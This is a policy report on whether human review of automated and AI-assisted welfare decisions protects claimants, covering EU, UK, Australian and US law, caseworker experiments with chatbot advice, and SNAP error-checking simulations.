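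LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London's local government technology office and the law firm Shoosmiths, points out that human review has two legal functions. It helps determine whether a decision counts as "solely automated", and it is a safeguard that the law often requires when the decision is not. A reviewer's involvement can therefore exempt an agency from the stricter rules for solely automated decisions while being the main protection left to the claimant. If the review is only nominal, the claimant loses the protection of both the stricter rules and the review.

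### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping someone's benefit clearly has such an effect. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treats the article as a ban in principle, so a claimant doesn't have to object for it to apply.

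The ban has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Welfare agencies mostly need the last. The authorising law must contain safeguards, including measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. It must also let the claimant ask for human intervention, give their side and challenge the result. People subject to such decisions can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". An agency that can say an official decided the case has none of these obligations under Article 22.

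A German credit agency, SCHUFA, tried a similar argument. It scored a woman's ability to repay a loan and sent the score to a lender, which turned her down. When she asked how the score worked, SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but called the details a trade secret. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

The court rejected this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to deal with someone. Otherwise, the court reasoned, companies could avoid Article 22 by describing the score as mere preparation. The woman would also have been unable to get an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have owed her one and the bank would not have had one.

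The judgment depends heavily on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, stresses that the score counted as a decision because of this finding. A score that a lender weighed against plenty of other evidence might not count as a decision.

### Is a welfare risk score a decision?

Welfare agencies often produce and use their own scores, so the SCHUFA judgment applies to them only by analogy. When one agency holds both the score and the reasons for the final decision, the claimant at least knows whom to ask. But the agency could avoid Article 22 much as SCHUFA tried to, by calling its score preparatory.

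The Dutch childcare model shows how the test might work. For a new claim, a high score held up the first payment until an official had finished a review, which sometimes took months. No official weighed the parent's circumstances before the delay began, and a few months without childcare money is serious for a low-income family. There is a good argument that holding up the payment was an automated decision.

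The later decision to reduce or stop the benefit is harder to bring under Article 22. Officials did so in 60–70% of the selected claims, well short of "almost all", and they could hardly have drawn strongly on a score they had not seen. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, most of these decisions probably count as human. They were also often very unfair, so whether a decision counts as human in law is a poor guide to its quality.

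A high rate of agreement wouldn't settle the question either, because officials who check every payslip can agree with an accurate tool as often as officials who never open a file. Only the second group resembles the banks in SCHUFA. To show that its officials worked differently, the agency would need records of what they did.

### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but rewrote Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.

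The Act does not define "meaningful", though it lets a minister specify, with Parliament's approval, which cases count. It sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so an "approve" button that everybody always presses would probably be enough for them, whereas a welfare agency has to show more.

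The Act also narrowed the ban, which now applies mainly to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. An agency that uses medical records to decide a disability claim still needs either meaningful human involvement or one of the permitted grounds, such as a law that authorises the decision for reasons of substantial public interest. If a benefit depends only on age and address, the agency can usually let software decide, provided it informs claimants and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

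The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, calls this a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026). The difference matters most to people who don't complain, because a prohibition protects them without their having to challenge a decision.

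ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from March, explains what the regulator expects of a reviewer. The person should:

- review the case early enough to affect the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- understand the system's logic, limitations and risks; and
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer has to do this for every decision, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as involvement. On these criteria, Australia's home care decisions would be solely automated, because neither the assessor nor the delegate has the authority to change the result.

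The ICO's draft also requires human involvement to come before the agency applies the decision to the person. If software suspends a payment and an official checks the case a week later, the check comes too late to make the suspension a human decision.

However, the draft has a gap that could matter for welfare. It does not treat software as making a decision when the software merely applies a simple rule set by a human, such as a list of payment cards that a shop accepts. That exception is sensible for payment cards, but an agency might argue that Robodebt's income averaging was also just a rule set by humans, in which case the safeguards would not cover it.

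Most of these expectations are not new. In 2019 the ICO reported that it and its European counterpart already wanted reviewers to have the "authority and competence" to go against a recommendation. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) also relays the regulator's warning that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs.

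Agencies and companies still don't apply the idea of meaningful human involvement consistently, according to ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026). ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives a recruitment example in which a manager weighs up the successful candidate's answers and score but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low score. The manager may have made a human decision about the first candidate and an automated one about the second. A benefits office could also make both kinds of decision if its staff read difficult files carefully and cleared the rest in bulk.

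The ICO's new guidance was still not final in mid-November 2026, when its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The older version stays in place until the ICO finishes the new one, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026) reports that the ICO must also write a statutory code of practice under regulations that took effect on 12 May.

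### The EU's AI Act

Annex III of the EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act exempts from this category some tools that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, but not tools that profile individuals. A welfare risk score would therefore normally be high-risk even when an official makes the final decision.

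Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware that they may rely on the system too much, which the article calls automation bias. Under Article 26, the agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

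These duties would have helped the Dutch childcare reviewers, who did not know why the model had selected a claim. But people who are aware of a bias may still fail to resist it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals warned about a discriminatory model followed that model as often as others followed a fair one. Article 14 requires conditions in which people could catch errors, but it does not set a share of errors that they must catch.

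None of this yet binds most welfare agencies. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that followed in July, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that the rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027.

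Older tools may have longer to comply. The original Act set a deadline of 2 August 2030 in a provision about systems that were in use before the high-risk rules began. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the same date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities but presents it as a new extension. The most likely reading is that a risk score introduced in 2028 must comply from the start, while one already running in 2027 has until 2030 unless the agency significantly changes its design.

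The amendment also weakened a duty that already applied. Agencies previously had to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. But the European Union made it easier for agencies to look for discrimination by letting them process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An agency could use such data to check whether its tool wrongly flags one minority more than others.

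Much welfare software will fall outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. Robodebt would probably have fallen outside it too. The lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, said the scheme "was not technically an AI system".

### Review in Australia and reasons in the United States

Australia still has no single rule like Article 22. The Robodebt Royal Commission found that Parliament had authorised automation in many separate laws, without common standards for review and appeal, and called for a consistent legal framework. According to IDM, the Commission wanted agencies to tell people in plain language when they automate decisions, offer a clear route to review, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms.

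The government accepted the call for a framework in 2023 and began consulting on one in November 2024. Slow progress has held up other protections, including the employment department's safeguards for people who use digital job services. In October 2026 the Ombudsman was still asking for a law to fix one tool, the home care algorithm.

A narrower change takes effect on 10 December 2026. Under privacy legislation that Parliament passed in 2024, organisations will have to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that they use computer programs to make or help make. This covers tools that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so an agency can't avoid it by adding a reviewer. But these descriptions will be general, so a claimant won't learn from them why their own payment stopped.

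In the United States, the constitutional right to due process gives claimants a better chance of getting individual reasons. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients notice, reasons and a hearing before it ends their payments. These rights apply whether a person or a computer made the first decision.

Idaho used a formula to calculate individual care budgets for disabled people and sent notices that did not adequately explain cuts. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the cuts. The following year, the trial court found the formula too unreliable to satisfy due process, partly because the state had built it on poor data. A claimant could therefore challenge the notice first, then challenge the formula after learning how it worked.

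Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite several cases in which agencies failed to meet these standards, including the Idaho appeal and two from Arkansas, *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016) and *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022). They also report that many claimants go to hearings without a lawyer and can't make sense of the system they are challenging. Hearing officers, they write, often defer to the software or have nothing else to apply because it has displaced other criteria. The hearing officer may therefore have no better means of judging the case than the caseworker did.

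### Green's case against oversight rules

Most of these laws rest on the assumption that a suitably trained and empowered person can catch a tool's mistakes. Ben Green disputes this in a 2022 paper that examined 41 policies on human oversight. He argues that policies restricting solely automated decisions encourage agencies to add a person who approves everything. Policies that stress officials' freedom to disagree with the tool rely, he argues, on overrides that often make decisions worse, and those that call for meaningful involvement require skills that experiments suggest people don't have.

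He also argues that such policies do harm by making flawed tools look acceptable. A government that could not defend fully automated fraud accusations can defend the same system if an official signs each one. The signature reassures the public and leaves the official to take the blame if something goes wrong.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using a tool, an agency would have to justify having an algorithm in that decision at all and present evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then examine and reject the proposal. Without such evidence, an agency could not rely on human oversight to make the tool acceptable.

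Supporters of the existing rules reply that imperfect protection is better than none. The legal charity Public Law Project made this case when Parliament was debating the British reform. In its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*, the charity concedes that a human in the loop is "not a panacea" but describes it as a working safety net. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, itself cites human involvement as a key safeguard in its use of algorithms to detect fraud.

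The charity's example is a computer that predicts fraud and suspends someone's Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, before anyone looks at the case. Keeping the ban for sensitive data would not necessarily prevent this, because a model can discriminate through postcodes without using ethnicity. The new rights to respond and contest might not help in time either, because claimants who don't know that software stopped their money have little reason to ask for a human to review the decision. Public Law Project warned that the bill did not clearly require a personal notice when the agency takes the decision, so a department might publish only general information online.

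Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, officials overturned thousands of alleged failures that job seekers would otherwise have had to appeal, but they also took part in all the unlawful cancellations.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since Green does not want governments to drop human review and change nothing else. The British reform came closer to doing that, because it relaxed the ban for many decisions without first requiring agencies to prove that their tools, or the people checking them, were reliable.

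Green's demand for proof can delay a useful tool. The risk score in the Colorado trial seems to have spared some children a hospital visit, and a long approval process would have postponed that benefit. But a randomised trial is the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce. A welfare agency could run such a trial of a new fraud flag, provided it kept paying everyone until the results were in.

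## What changes when the tool is a language model?

Most of the tools described so far give officials a score, a flag or an amount, whereas a language model gives them text. An agency can use one to answer officials' questions about the rules, summarise a claimant's file or extract figures from it, and draft a decision or the letter explaining it.

In an invented case, a woman in California applies for food assistance. She cleaned offices until March, and her 60-page file contains her payslips and, on page 41, a letter from her employer ending the job. A data match might wrongly flag her because of her wages, but an official who opened the file could still find the letter. If a language model summarises the file and leaves out the letter, the official may never learn that it exists. If the model also drafts a refusal, the official receives a wrong result with plausible reasons for it.

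Language models could also help claimants. Benefit rules take years to learn, and a model might point out a deduction that a caseworker would have missed. A model that reads every document could find people who receive too little as well as people who receive too much. Models could speed up decisions too, which matters to people with no income.

### Answering questions about the rules

The British government has tested GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers the public's questions from official guidance. According to Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*, the assistant's accuracy rose from 76% to 90% in internal tests. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which develops it, counts an answer as accurate only if it fully meets official content standards. Partial answers remained a key source of error. A reply that gives the income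 limit for childcare help but leaves out an exception could lead an eligible parent not to apply.

*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the government's own account, reports that users liked being able to check answers at the source and that the safeguards stopped all 508 attempts to trick the assistant into giving an inappropriate or harmful reply. These results concern the quality of the answers and do not show whether people went on to claim what they were entitled to.

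Some applicants may prefer software to an official. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people who had applied for food assistance in the United States and been rejected at least once. The participants tried an assistant built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They expected people to ask questions more freely when they felt "watched less". But many favored either the software or a caseworker without clear evidence of which was more reliable. The researchers warn that applicants could trust such a tool too much.

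A good assistant should also admit when it doesn't know something. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer to a factual question, and calls this the hallucination rate. The October figures below come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

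| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate | Month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% | November |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% | November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% | October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% | October |

Knowing more doesn't necessarily make a model guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest rate in the table, although only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the firm's factual questions correctly. Google's two models show a trade-off between giving more correct answers and giving fewer wrong ones. Out of 100 questions, Carbon gets about 58 right and 5 wrong and declines 37, while Argon gets 48 right and 2 wrong and declines 50. A caseworker who reads "I don't know" can look up the rule, whereas a confident guess gives no warning that they need to.

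Artificial Analysis (2025) attributes the guessing partly to tests that reward right answers without penalising wrong ones, which encourages developers to build models that attempt every question. The behaviour can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra. If a supplier replaces the model behind an agency's assistant, the assistant could guess more often even though it looks the same to officials.

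These tests cover general knowledge, not benefit rules. An agency can let its assistant search the policy manual, which should reduce guessing, but the assistant must still identify questions the manual doesn't settle.

### Right and wrong advice for caseworkers

A chatbot's accuracy on its own doesn't show how accurate its users will be. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested this with caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for many programmes, including the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the American food benefit formerly called food stamps.

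Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers each took a 45-question multiple-choice test. The researchers based the questions on mistakes that official SNAP audits commonly find, and at least two experienced auditors confirmed each answer. One question asked whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The answer is yes if the client is 60 or older or legally disabled, but no for other adults.

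The researchers randomly chose 31 caseworkers to work without suggestions. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had collected right and wrong suggestions in advance from older OpenAI models, and they controlled how many wrong ones each caseworker saw, from none to 21. The results therefore don't depend on how accurate those models were.

| Suggestions | Share correct | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' mean accuracy |
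|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 31 | 49% |
| Low quality | 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| Medium quality | 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| High quality | 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Accurate suggestions helped a lot, but caseworkers would have scored much higher if they had copied them. Once the suggestions were more than about 80% accurate, further improvements raised caseworkers' scores less and less, which Gosciak and colleagues call an "AI underreliance plateau". The problem was worst on harder questions. Caseworkers answered 22% of the hard questions correctly without help, and still only 65% when every suggestion was correct.

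Caseworkers were also bad at rejecting wrong advice. On the 35 questions for which the researchers had a plausible wrong suggestion, caseworkers answered 38% correctly with no suggestion, 73% with a correct one and only about 20% with a wrong one. Each question had four or five options, so they could have done about as well by guessing at random.

Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, by about two thirds. Most caseworkers would have answered these questions correctly on their own, so they apparently trusted the chatbot over their own knowledge. However, only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

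The caseworkers couldn't tell good chatbots from bad ones. There was almost no correlation (0.04) between how accurate they thought the suggestions were and their actual accuracy. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and the researchers found no significant difference in how often they agreed with better and worse chatbots.

We can use these results to estimate how accurate a chatbot has to be before it helps. On easy questions, caseworkers scored 75% alone, about 85% with a correct suggestion and roughly 25% with a wrong one. If *p* is the share of suggestions that are correct, the chatbot makes no difference when:

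85*p* + 25(1 − *p*) = 75, so *p* ≈ 83%

Below that level, the chatbot makes caseworkers worse at easy questions. On hard questions, the threshold is below 20%, because caseworkers knew so few of the answers that even a poor chatbot improved their average. An agency might therefore benefit more from a chatbot if staff used it only for rules they didn't know. Gosciak and colleagues suggest instead keeping chatbots away from the most consequential questions, such as eligibility. The two restrictions conflict when an eligibility rule is obscure, because caseworkers then need the most help and a wrong answer could do the client the most harm.

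One limit of the experiment is that its caseworkers advise applicants and don't decide claims. Government eligibility workers, who do decide them, know SNAP better, so they might catch more errors. But they would also find more of the questions easy, and wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions.

The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, while a caseworker at work could open the policy manual. They also picked the most plausible wrong suggestions, which were probably harder to spot than average. About 37% of participants failed a demanding attention check, though excluding them gave similar results.

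Real conversations with clients are also less structured than multiple-choice questions. Nava, a company that worked with the researchers, built a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles. The chatbot answered 85% of 89 questions correctly when they were multiple-choice, but only 76% when it had to write its own answers.

The suggestions didn't save time either. Caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with them and 38 without. In practice, caseworkers would also have to type their questions, which they didn't have to do in this experiment.

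### When the official reads a summary

An official who gets a wrong answer about a rule can look the rule up, but a summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose the summary of the Californian woman's file says that she cleaned offices for $1,900 a month and lists her payslips. The official sees nothing on the screen to suggest that the job has ended, so he counts the $1,900 as current income and refuses her claim.

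Links to the original documents are a sensible safeguard against invented facts, because an official can click on an income figure of $1,900 and see the payslip. But if the summary omits a letter on page 41, there is no link to it. To find the omission, the official has to read the file, which takes the time the summary was meant to save. The screeners in Allegheny County caught wrong risk scores partly because they opened records that still contained a family's correct history. They would have had more trouble if they had seen only a summary produced from the faulty data.

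*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) examines whether language models could follow a family's progress through its case notes. The researchers, who worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency, reported that the models could trace themes over time but could not correctly identify which notes contained information about the family's goals, especially in complex cases. They concluded that this task required a social worker's judgement. Summarising a benefit claim also consists mainly of picking out the relevant documents, although a letter ending a job is easier to recognise than a sign that a parent is coping better.

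More recent models still miss things in long documents. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported results from a test using 100 professional documents totalling 4,592 pages, with tables, footnotes and exclusions. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, met all the experts' criteria on only 33.2% of tasks. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, which may do better.

A model can score 33.2% and still get most of the details right. If a task has 12 requirements and a model meets each of them 91% of the time, it will meet all 12 only about 32% of the time. Meeting every requirement is a demanding standard for a general summary, but a reasonable one for a benefit claim that depends on a person's wages, rent, household and immigration status all being right.

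Governments have published little about how well language models summarise claimants' files. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tested a more general tool, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside office software such as email and word processors. The trial ran from October 2024 to March 2025 with 3,549 staff, and the department evaluated it with surveys, interviews and statistical analysis (DWP, 2026). According to *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026), staff saved an average of 19 minutes a day and 73% reported better work.

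The trial focused on central office staff, so it provides little evidence about benefit decisions. Staff opinions are also a weak test of summaries, because people can't report an omission they haven't noticed. GDS's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026), a review of AI projects across the British government, found that other teams often struggled to demonstrate value early on.

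### When the software writes the reasons

An official who writes a refusal has to find a reason for it, and may discover that there isn't one. If a language model drafts the refusal, the draft supplies a reason, and the official only has to decide whether it sounds right. Asking officials to justify a decision without mentioning the tool's output also becomes a weak test, because they can repeat the draft's reasons without having checked them.

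A claimant may find a refusal explained by a language model more convincing than a bare refusal. If the letter cites the right regulation and gives an exact income figure, she may assume that someone has studied her case and decide not to appeal. If she does appeal, the reviewer receives a file that looks complete.

Agencies sent bad letters long before they had language models, as Idaho's notices about care budgets showed. A clear explanation of each step from a model would help claimants see what to dispute, provided it matched how the agency reached its decision.

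Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built software to check whether the reasons in a benefit letter legally support the outcome. A language model translates California's SNAP rules, and then the letter's reasons, into logical statements. A separate program tests whether the rules, the facts of the case and the outcome can all be true together. If they can't, it lists the rules involved in the conflict.

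The software was tested on letters from 50 appeal cases. The faulty versions kept the agency's reasons but reversed the outcome, so a letter might say that someone qualified because their income was too high. The software classified about 98% of the letters correctly, but it was less reliable at identifying which rule was involved, especially in cases about income.

These contradictions were unusually easy to find. A language model is more likely to draft a letter with valid reasoning but wrong facts. In one of the real cases, a person living alone in San Diego had $728.11 in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit. The total of $2,678.41 was over the $2,082 limit, so the agency's reasons supported ending the food benefit.

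Suppose the unemployment benefit had really been $1,195.03 and a model had misread the document. The true total would be $1,923.14, which is under the limit, but a letter quoting the higher figure would look just as convincing. The checking software would also approve the letter if it took its facts from the same misreading. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla stress that their software assesses the justification, not whether the decision was correct. Someone would have to compare the letter with the original document to catch this error.

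### Checking food benefits before payment

American states have a strong financial reason to use AI to find mistakes in SNAP. Under a federal law passed in 2025, from October 2027 states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits, which the federal government has traditionally paid in full. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* puts the states' share at 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on the error rate, and reports a national rate of 10.62% in fiscal year 2025. Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have already invested in AI that flags possible problems in SNAP cases. According to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026), many of these problems are innocent, since the application process is full of confusion and accidental mistakes.

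*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates how such tools might help. After a caseworker has worked out a household's benefit, a state can have an experienced reviewer check the case before paying. Reviewers can't check every case, so the study compares three ways of directing their work. The first uses a risk score to rank cases by their chance of containing an error. The second uses AI flags, which would point to particular discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a payslip. The third combines the two, so that reviewers check the flags first, in order of risk, and then search high-risk cases without flags.

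The simulation used audits of random samples of SNAP households, which record the errors that auditors found and their causes. Chohlas-Wood trained the risk model on audits from 2022 and 2023 and applied it to cases from 2024. Chohlas-Wood assumed that AI could detect errors visible in the paperwork, such as a mistyped wage, but not income that an applicant had never mentioned. No language model read any files; the simulation flagged each detectable error with a probability of 80% and added enough false flags that 80% of all flags were correct.

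| | Risk score only | AI flags only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed time per check | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes for a flag, 10 for a search |
| Assumed chance of correcting an existing error | 50% | 80% | 80% for a flag, 50% for a search |
| Jurisdictions brought below 6%, out of 27 | 25 | 19 | 26 |

The 27 jurisdictions are the states, plus the District of Columbia, that started the simulation at or above 6%. In the typical jurisdiction where both methods reached the target, using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as the combined method. AI flags worked very well in California but could not bring Massachusetts below 6%, because too many of the state's errors did not show up in the paperwork.

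The combined method's low cost follows largely from the assumptions. In an hour, a reviewer could check 12 flags, of which 80% would be correct, and fix 80% of those, or about 7.7 errors. In the same hour, a reviewer using only a risk score could search six parts of a case, such as earned income or housing costs. Even if all six contained errors, the reviewer would fix only three on average. Chohlas-Wood varied many of the assumptions, and the combined method remained cheaper in most jurisdictions. But its advantage fell from about seven times to 2.8 times when ordinary searches succeeded 80% of the time instead of 50%.

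The study didn't separately vary the precision of the flags, and its figure of 80% is probably optimistic for a new tool. If only 27% of the flags were correct, as in the invented agency described earlier, an hour's work would fix about 2.6 errors. Reviewers might also ask many more applicants for documents to resolve incorrect flags.

The error rate counts underpayments as well as overpayments, so correcting a $100 underpayment lowers a state's error rate as much as recovering a $100 overpayment. This gives states a reason to find people who are getting too little, which is one of the best arguments for the technology. However, the study doesn't report how much of the simulated gain comes from underpayments.

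The simulation also can't count wrongful denials, because the audits it uses cover only households that receive SNAP. A state could therefore improve its error rate by turning away people with complicated but valid claims. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that the simulation doesn't show whether AI would reduce wrongful denials, and warns that wrong flags could delay payments or lead to burdensome requests for documents.

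Many refusals may have nothing to do with a family's income. In Missouri, SNAP call centres were so overloaded that many applicants could not complete the required interview. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) reports that nearly half of the state's denials were procedural, meaning the applicant had missed a step such as the interview. A federal judge ruled that the system violated applicants' right to due process. If AI flags led reviewers to request more documents by telephone, the extra calls could add to this kind of backlog while the official error rate improved.

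### Why 98% accuracy isn't enough

Suppose a language model prepares a million benefit decisions and gets 98% of them right, leaving 20,000 wrong. If officials review every decision and catch 30% of the errors, they correct 6,000 and approve the other 14,000. If they catch only 20%, as the Los Angeles caseworkers did, they approve 16,000.

Accuracy still matters a great deal. In a million decisions, a model that was right 90% of the time would make 100,000 errors, and officials would have to catch 86% of them to leave only 14,000. That would be a large improvement if officials working alone made 50,000 errors.

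A total of 14,000 errors doesn't show who is harmed. Some of the errors may be in claimants' favour. The rest could fall mainly on people whose papers the model is more likely to misread, such as those with irregular earnings or documents in another language. One model may also misread the same kind of document in every office, so someone it wrongly refuses may be refused again when they reapply.

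Catching these errors is tedious work. If the model is 98% accurate, an official who reviews 25 decisions a day will see one error every two days on average, and nothing distinguishes it from the other 49 decisions. Automation bias may also grow as the official gets used to the model being right.

Summaries could limit what even a careful official can catch. Suppose half of the 20,000 errors arise because a summary left out a document. Officials who read only the summaries will have no evidence of those 10,000 errors, so those wrong decisions will probably remain even if officials catch every other mistake. They could find the missing documents by reading the original files, but then the summaries would save them very little time.

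## How can an agency make human review work, and check that it does?

An agency that wants officials to catch a tool's errors has to give them evidence, time and the power to act, all of which cost money. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban wrote their guide for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights organisation, and a network of benefits advocates. They recommend many ways to improve review but concede that research has not established which ones work in benefits offices. An agency therefore has to choose safeguards with limited evidence, then measure how well its reviewers catch errors.

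### Seven safeguards

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the source records behind an output | The official can't see the error | Reading time | Indirect, from child protection |
| Record a provisional judgement before the output appears | The output sways the official | An extra step; officials may ignore good advice | Tested, but not on benefits officials |
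| Allow enough time for each case | Approving is the only way to keep up | Staff | Proposed |
| Make an override no harder than an approval | Officials approve outputs they doubt | More mistaken overrides | Proposed |
| Separate review from savings targets | Wrong refusals look like success | A simple performance measure | Proposed |
| Keep paying until someone has checked the facts | Eligible people go without money | Some overpayments | Tried in Britain without a control group |
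| Give notice, reasons and a person to reach | Claimants can't correct the error | Staff to answer them | Partly tested |

Source records help only if they contain something that could expose the mistake. The vehicle record in Telangana probably did, but Michigan's quarterly wage records did not. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want officials to see what the claimant submitted, so they don't have to rely on the tool's interpretation of it.

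Asking officials to decide before they see the output has better support. The guide cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues, in which wrong outputs swayed people less if they had already made their own judgement. The language models that played welfare reviewers in the simulation described earlier behaved similarly. But an official in a hurry might enter any decision just to move on to the next step. An agency could test the procedure on its own staff by randomly choosing which cases show the output first.

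The invented agency with 6,700 flags could probably give reviewers half an hour for each one. That would take 3,350 hours, or about two full-time staff for a year, compared with about 450 hours at four minutes each. If the extra 2,900 hours raised the catch rate by only ten percentage points, they would spare another 490 eligible people, at about six hours of staff time per person.

The agency could make overriding as easy as approving by asking for the same short note in both cases, naming the fact the official relied on. This would slow approvals, and it wouldn't prevent mistaken overrides like those in Sweden. Nobody has tested it in a benefits office. Andhra Pradesh's ample provision for manual overrides is encouraging, but its payment system differed from Jharkhand's in other ways.

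Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also warn against rewarding staff for speed. An agency could go further by keeping reviewers out of the team responsible for delivering the savings, and by giving them equal credit for a correct refusal and a correct restoration. It would still need to know which decisions were correct, which it can't learn from savings figures.

Some experimental evidence supports better contact with claimants. Daw and colleagues cite a field experiment in Los Angeles in which letting food benefit applicants call for an interview when it suited them increased approvals by 6%. But a letter inviting people to call is little use if nobody answers. In Missouri, callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue, and some people rang ten to twenty times. *Building Resilience* (2025), which deals with American unemployment insurance, lists unclear letters and application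 forms among the causes of improper denials.

### What happened when Britain stopped payments first

HMRC's use of travel records, described at the start of this report, shows what can happen when an agency stops payments before checking the facts. HMRC stopped Eve Craven's child benefit after she took her son to New York for five days, according to the BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments*. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports the cases of a family who never left because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, and of parents who booked business trips and then changed their plans.

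HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making and that staff had made each suspension by hand, following guidance. But they did so without the payroll check that could have cleared many families.

About 14,400 of the 23,794 families, or roughly 60%, turned out to be still entitled. Marks gave Parliament that figure in September 2026 and said that about 9,300 families were ineligible and 100 cases were still open. HMRC had earlier said it was "confident" that it had suspended the majority correctly, and The Detail obtained an internal document that predicted 64%.

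The share of closed cases found ineligible rose from 8% at the end of December to 41% at the end of February, partly because families who could prove their eligibility tended to do so quickly. Many of the cases closed later probably involved families who had never replied. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17,000 child benefit claims after data-sharing bungle* (2026) reports that HMRC had heard nothing in about 5,600 cases by the end of the year and deemed those people to have left the country. Many probably had, but some may have missed the letters or given up, so the true number of eligible families could be higher than 14,400. It could also be lower, because HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents.

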